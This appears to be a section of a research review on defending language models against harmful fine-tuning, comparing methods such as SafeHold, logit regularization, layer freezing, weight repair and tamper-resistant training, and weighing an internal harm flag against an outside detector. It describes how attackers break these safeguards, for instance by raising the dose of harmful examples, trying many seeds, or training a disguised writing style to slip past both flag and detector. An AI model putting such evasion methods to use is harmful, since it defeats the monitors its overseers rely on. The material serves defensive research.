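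The provider doesn't need to work out which customer examples are harmful. This is useful because the subject of a harmful example doesn't reliably predict which harmful requests the model will answer after training on it. Qwen2.5-Coder gave more harmful answers to requests for malicious code after training on general harmful examples than on harmful examples about code.

Tian and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for two passes, then tested them on three sets of harmful coding requests. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests from XSTest and how many HumanEval programming problems they solved on the first attempt. The table gives averages over the five models.

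| | Original models | Harmful fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning with SafeHold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 52.0% | 95.1% | 23.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.3% | 59.0% | 2.7% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 42.0% | 38.2% | 48.4% |

SafeHold cut attack success by 72 points. The original models already complied with about half of these requests, so SafeHold made them safer than they were before the attack. It is safety training that runs at the same time as the attack. Each update uses one customer example and all eight refusals, so over 600 updates the model trains on refusals 4,800 times and on harmful answers 600 times. This may be why attack success fell from 36% after the first pass to 23% after the second, even though the model saw the same harmful examples again.

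The 59% refusal rate on harmless requests is strange for models that had just learned to comply. Lee and colleagues found no such refusals in the attacked models they tested on XSTest. The original models' 4.3% is therefore a safer comparison for SafeHold's 2.7%. The HumanEval gain over the original models is also hard to explain, since the training data consisted of harmful requests and refusals, but there is no sign that SafeHold damaged the models' coding.

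The results depend a lot on the weight given to the refusal loss. On DeepSeek-Coder, attack success was 35% at the default weight of 1.0, but 70% at 0.5 and 59% at 2.0. A provider might need to tune the weight for each model it offers. Tian and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about SafeHold.

### Why the first token isn't enough

SafeHold trains the model on whole refusals because a refusal can turn into a harmful answer partway through. This happened in 22 of the 32 cases where Qwen2.5-Coder had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal, in 52 of 68 where the chance was between 60% and 90%, and in nine of ten where it was lower. When Tian and colleagues combined anchoring with training on only the first token of the refusal, average attack success was 62%, compared with 23% for the full method.

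A flag needs protection throughout the answer for the same reason. A provider could adapt SafeHold by replacing the eight refusals with stored harmful answers and adding a loss whenever the flag's probability in those answers moved away from its original value. The model would then train on contradictory examples, because the attacker's harmful answers would lack flags and the provider's would include them. SafeHold has the same conflict over refusals, and the model mostly kept refusing.

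The anchoring formula would need a change, however. Suppose the flag had an original probability q of 0.2 in harmful text, and consider only two outcomes, flag or no flag. SafeHold puts the current probability first, as KL(p | q). The gradient of that term pulls the flag's log-odds z back towards their original value z₀ with strength

p(1 − p)(z₀ − z)

If the attack has reduced p to 0.001, the pull is only about 0.006, because the flag contributes almost nothing to the loss when p is that small. Reversing the order to KL(q | p) makes the pull q − p, or about 0.2, which is 36 times as strong. The provider would also have to include harmless answers, or the model might learn to raise the flag everywhere.

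SafeHold may also help detectors that read activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, the model used in the flag experiment, harmful fine-tuning rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 72 degrees without SafeHold and 26 degrees with it. If nothing else changed, a probe along the original direction would keep 31% of the gap between its average scores for harmful and harmless requests without SafeHold, and 90% with it. The 72-degree rotation is much larger than the 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos measured after harmless training, so harmful fine-tuning may degrade frozen probes more than those results suggested.

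### Holding a token's logit in place

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose a simpler method called safety token regularization. They choose a few words common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and penalise any change in the logits of those tokens while the customer's training runs:

L = L_customer + λ · average over positions of Σₖ (original logitₖ − current logitₖ)²

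The sum is over the chosen tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The provider doesn't need its own harmful prompts, because the method compares the two models on the customer's text.

Bach and Tran tested the penalty with 100 harmful examples from Qi, Zeng and colleagues, whose data the flag experiment also used. On Llama 2, ordinary LoRA training raised the share of harmful responses from 0% to 62.3%, and holding either "I" or "cannot" in place kept it at 0%. On Llama 3, ordinary LoRA training raised the share from 12.7% to 47.3%. It was 13.5% with only "I" held in place, 7.7% with only "cannot", and 4.0% with both. These scores count only harmful responses, so a model that stopped answering coherently would also do well. In a separate test on everyday instructions, though, the penalty barely affected how well the model learned the customer's data.

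Bach and Tran found that holding randomly chosen tokens in place also made the fine-tuned models safer, so the method may have little to do with refusal words. The penalty might keep the whole model closer to the original. In that case, a flag could benefit even if it wasn't one of the chosen tokens.

The obvious next step is to add the flag to the list, which suits this method well. An attacker's examples contain harmful answers, where the flag's logit should stay high, so the penalty would use the attacker's own text to protect the flag. The penalty would be less useful against the obedience examples of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, which contain no harmful text. For those, the provider would also need stored harmful answers.

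Even if the flag's logit stays fixed, its probability can fall because other logits can rise. Suppose the flag has a probability of 0.2 at some position, the attacker's next word has 0.3, and all other tokens share 0.5. If only the logit of the attacker's word rises, that word's probability must exceed 99.6% before the flag's probability falls to Llama's threshold of 0.001. That could happen at some positions in the attacker's own examples, but it is unlikely at every position in a new harmful answer. To be safer, a provider could penalise changes in the flag's log-odds instead of its logit.

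With either method, the provider could also take an even simpler precaution and leave the flag out of the softmax when it computes the customer's loss. The flag's logit then has no effect on that loss, so the customer's examples can't lower the logit directly. They could still lower it indirectly by changing the shared weights.

Choosing λ may be the hard part in practice. Bach and Tran used larger values for risky datasets and smaller ones for harmless datasets, but a provider doesn't know which kind it has received. Each training step took 1.34 times as long with their method as with LoRA alone, partly because the original model also has to process the customer's text. At the batch size Tian and colleagues used, SafeHold processes nine texts per update instead of one, though the eight extra texts are short.

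### Freezing layers

Lee and colleagues tested whether a provider can protect refusals by making part of the model untrainable. They first ran an attacked model alongside its original and replaced the output of one layer in the attacked model with the original's. In each model, this began to restore refusals at a certain depth. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the attack on the layers above. In Llama 3.1 8B, they froze 18 of the 32 layers.

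After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama with freezing refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 5% after the same attack without freezing. Freezing still worked at ten examples but had failed by 25. At 100 examples, none of the six models refused more than 3% of requests.

With the lower layers frozen, the attack took effect in the layers it could still change. In the unfrozen Llama, restoring the original activations at layer 15 was enough to bring refusals back, but in the frozen version they had to be restored at layer 27 or 28. Protecting the upper layers instead doesn't solve the problem, since an attack confined to the lowest four layers still reduced refusal rates to between 0% and 32% across the six models.

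Refusal counts somewhat understate how well freezing worked. Llama Guard 3 rated fewer answers unsafe with freezing than without it on all six models. On OLMo 2 13B, the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Some of the safe answers repeated the request and then commented that it was illegal, which doesn't count as a refusal but gives an attacker nothing useful.

Freezing is therefore most useful for customers who include a few harmful examples by accident. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, Llama with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned the customer's task. At 15%, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%, so an attacker can get around freezing by using a higher share of harmful examples.

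There is little reason to expect freezing layers to protect a flag trained into the model's weights any better than it protects refusals. Changes in the upper layers can alter the activations that produce the flag's logit, even if the lower layers still carry intact information about harm. Freezing is better suited to protecting a probe on a frozen layer. If all the layers below the probe are frozen too, its scores on a given text can't change, whatever the customer trains above. The provider could keep its old threshold for the same text, though the attacked model would write different text from the original. Unlike the protection for refusals, this protection holds at any dose of harmful fine-tuning, but only if the frozen layers contain enough information for a good detector.

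### Repairing the weights afterwards

A provider can also try to remove the damage after training. Any update to a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, which mathematicians call its singular directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length 1, and the numbers σ, ordered from largest to smallest, give the size of each piece. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest pieces from each matrix in the attacker's update. This brought refusal rates on four models back to between 76% and 100%. Removing two random directions never raised the rate above 26%, although those directions also accounted for less of the update.

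How well the repair worked depended on how the attack was run. On Llama, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate in the first setup. The figure fell to 74% when the training changed more of the model's weight matrices, and to 35% when the training made eight passes through the examples instead of three. An honest customer could make either change. Attackers who know about the repair can defeat it completely.

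Repair can also remove improvements that an honest customer wanted from fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested repair on models fine-tuned on datasets that mixed harmful examples with a normal task, removing only as many directions as they needed to restore refusals. The models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting the reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's own answers match the reference wording.

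A provider could use the customer's full model to write answers and a repaired copy only to flag harmful ones. That would avoid the loss of quality but require a second pass over every answer. The provider could just as well use that second pass to run the original model with its flag, which the customer's training did not change.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues derive five checks from these failures. The table compares each check with the experiment in which Xhonneux and colleagues attached a flag module to an attacked Llama model.

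| Check | What went wrong in the tests by Lee and colleagues | The flag experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defence | Freezing and repair both ended at 0% refusal | The attack used a standard dataset |
| Report the range of doses | Freezing held at five examples and failed at 100 | One dose of about 100 examples |
| Test harmless requests | One repair reached 98% refusal but also refused 66% of harmless requests | 159 harmless prompts and a mathematics test |
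| Compare with a matched control | Shrinking the update worked as well as a more elaborate repair against informed attackers | A fixed-position flag and a module that refuses |
| Give the defender something to observe | A warning statistic caught three of 14 failed repairs | The flag's probability |

The flag's main gaps are in the first two checks. Testing only one amount of harmful fine-tuning can't show whether the module was close to failing. The flag does better on harmless requests.

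The comparison with a fixed-position flag is informative, but it isn't quite the control that Lee and colleagues have in mind. Refusals counted as detections in the flag experiment, so part of the benefit could come from added weights disturbing the attacker's update, whatever those weights were trained on. Training a module of the same size only on harmless text would show how much.

The last check is easier to do for a flag than for refusals. Testing refusals requires generating answers and judging them, but a provider can test a flag by running stored harmful answers through the customer's model and reading the flag's probability. If the flag passed the threshold on all of 300 such answers, the provider could be 95% confident that the miss rate on similar text was below 1%. A hidden trigger phrase could still defeat this test, and the customer's model may write harmful answers unlike the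 stored ones.

### Safeguards for released weights

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that outside monitoring no longer applies once a developer has released a model's weights. A flag could still matter to a company that hosts models its customers have fine-tuned elsewhere. That company can read the flag but can't control the training, so the flag would have to resist tampering on its own.

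The best-known attempt to build such resistance is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced for refusals and dangerous knowledge. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard and repeatedly simulates an attack on it. Each simulation fine-tunes the model for 64 steps and measures how well the safeguard still works. The developer then changes the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would do less damage. In symbols, the training minimises

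λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, E is the average over simulated attacks, L_TR is high when the safeguard fails after an attack, and L_retain is high when the model loses its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between L_TR and L_retain.

The first results for safeguards against dangerous knowledge looked strong. An unprotected Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with earlier safeguards scored over 60%. But TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

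TAR helped much less with refusals, which are closer to flags. After tampering, attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The model's score in a conversation test also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Qi, Wei and colleagues then reran the published tests of TAR and of RepNoise, another defence, which tries to turn a model's representations of harmful text into noise. Changing only the attack's random seed made both defences fail in some runs. The original RepNoise code had used the same order of training examples every time, so its tests contained no randomness. Small changes to the training settings or the prompt format could also reverse the results. The flag experiment could be misleading if it tested only one seed, since an attacker can try many and keep the one that works.

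Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest limiting claims of robustness to a stated attack, just as a safe may be certified to resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about flagging would include the number of harmful examples, the training settings and the number of attempts.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

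On this benchmark, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured safety and capability every 100 steps during attacks, multiplied them together and averaged the result over the attack. A model that stays safe by losing its capability therefore scores low. TAR came last of eleven models, at 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The TAR model's average capability was 0.144, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Tests of a flag trained to resist tampering would also need to measure capability, since a model that can no longer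 write a coherent harmful answer produces nothing for the flag to detect.

Some defences helped against weaker attacks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues also tried attacks limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this setting, Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, no defence they tuned brought the score below 0.82. This matches the freezing results, where protection worked at a low dose but disappeared at a higher one. Larger models were no safer, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

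### A flag inside the model or a detector outside it

A separate detector avoids most of these problems because the customer's training never changes it. Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to AdvBench requests, and it rated 84% to 98% of the six attacked models' answers unsafe, compared with 0% to 9% for the original models. These aren't true detection rates, since nobody checked which of the remaining answers were harmful, but the guard clearly kept working on models that had almost stopped refusing.

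The separate detector adds more computation each time the model runs than a flag does, since a flag adds almost none. A transformer's computation per token grows roughly with its number of parameters, so a detector with 1 billion parameters adds about 12% to the computation of a model with 8 billion, and little more than 1% to that of a model with 70 billion.

If the flag is in the customer's own model, the provider has to set and test its threshold again after every round of fine-tuning. Showing that false alarms stay below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless texts, or 3 million tokens if each text is 1,000 tokens long. If the customer's model has 8 billion parameters, the compute for that test would let the 1-billion-parameter detector read about 24 million tokens of real traffic. For a customer with less traffic than that, monitoring would take less compute with the separate detector, which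 needs testing only once, although its false alarm rate may still vary between customers' fields.

Using both makes sense if they miss different things. If the flag misses a share m₁ of harmful answers and the detector misses m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. With each missing 10%, the two together miss 1% if r is zero and 5.5% if r is 0.5. The benefit that Xhonneux and colleagues claim for adding a classifier depends on r, which nobody appears to have measured on models after hostile fine-tuning.

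Some overlap seems likely because developers often train detectors on the same public collections of harmful requests, so a kind of harm missing from those collections could get past both. A detector built from the same underlying model as the customer's may also misread the same unfamiliar text.

Hostile fine-tuning can weaken the flag without changing the detector. It can also teach the customer's model a disguised way of writing that the detector has never seen, though the model's own activations may still represent it as harmful. To get past both, an attacker has to weaken the flag and teach the disguise in the same training run, while keeping the model capable enough to be worth using. That is harder than defeating either one alone, but it also means that the correlation r depends on what the attacker is trying to do. A low r on ordinary benchmark prompts wouldn't guarantee a low r against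 someone who had trained a model to get past both.
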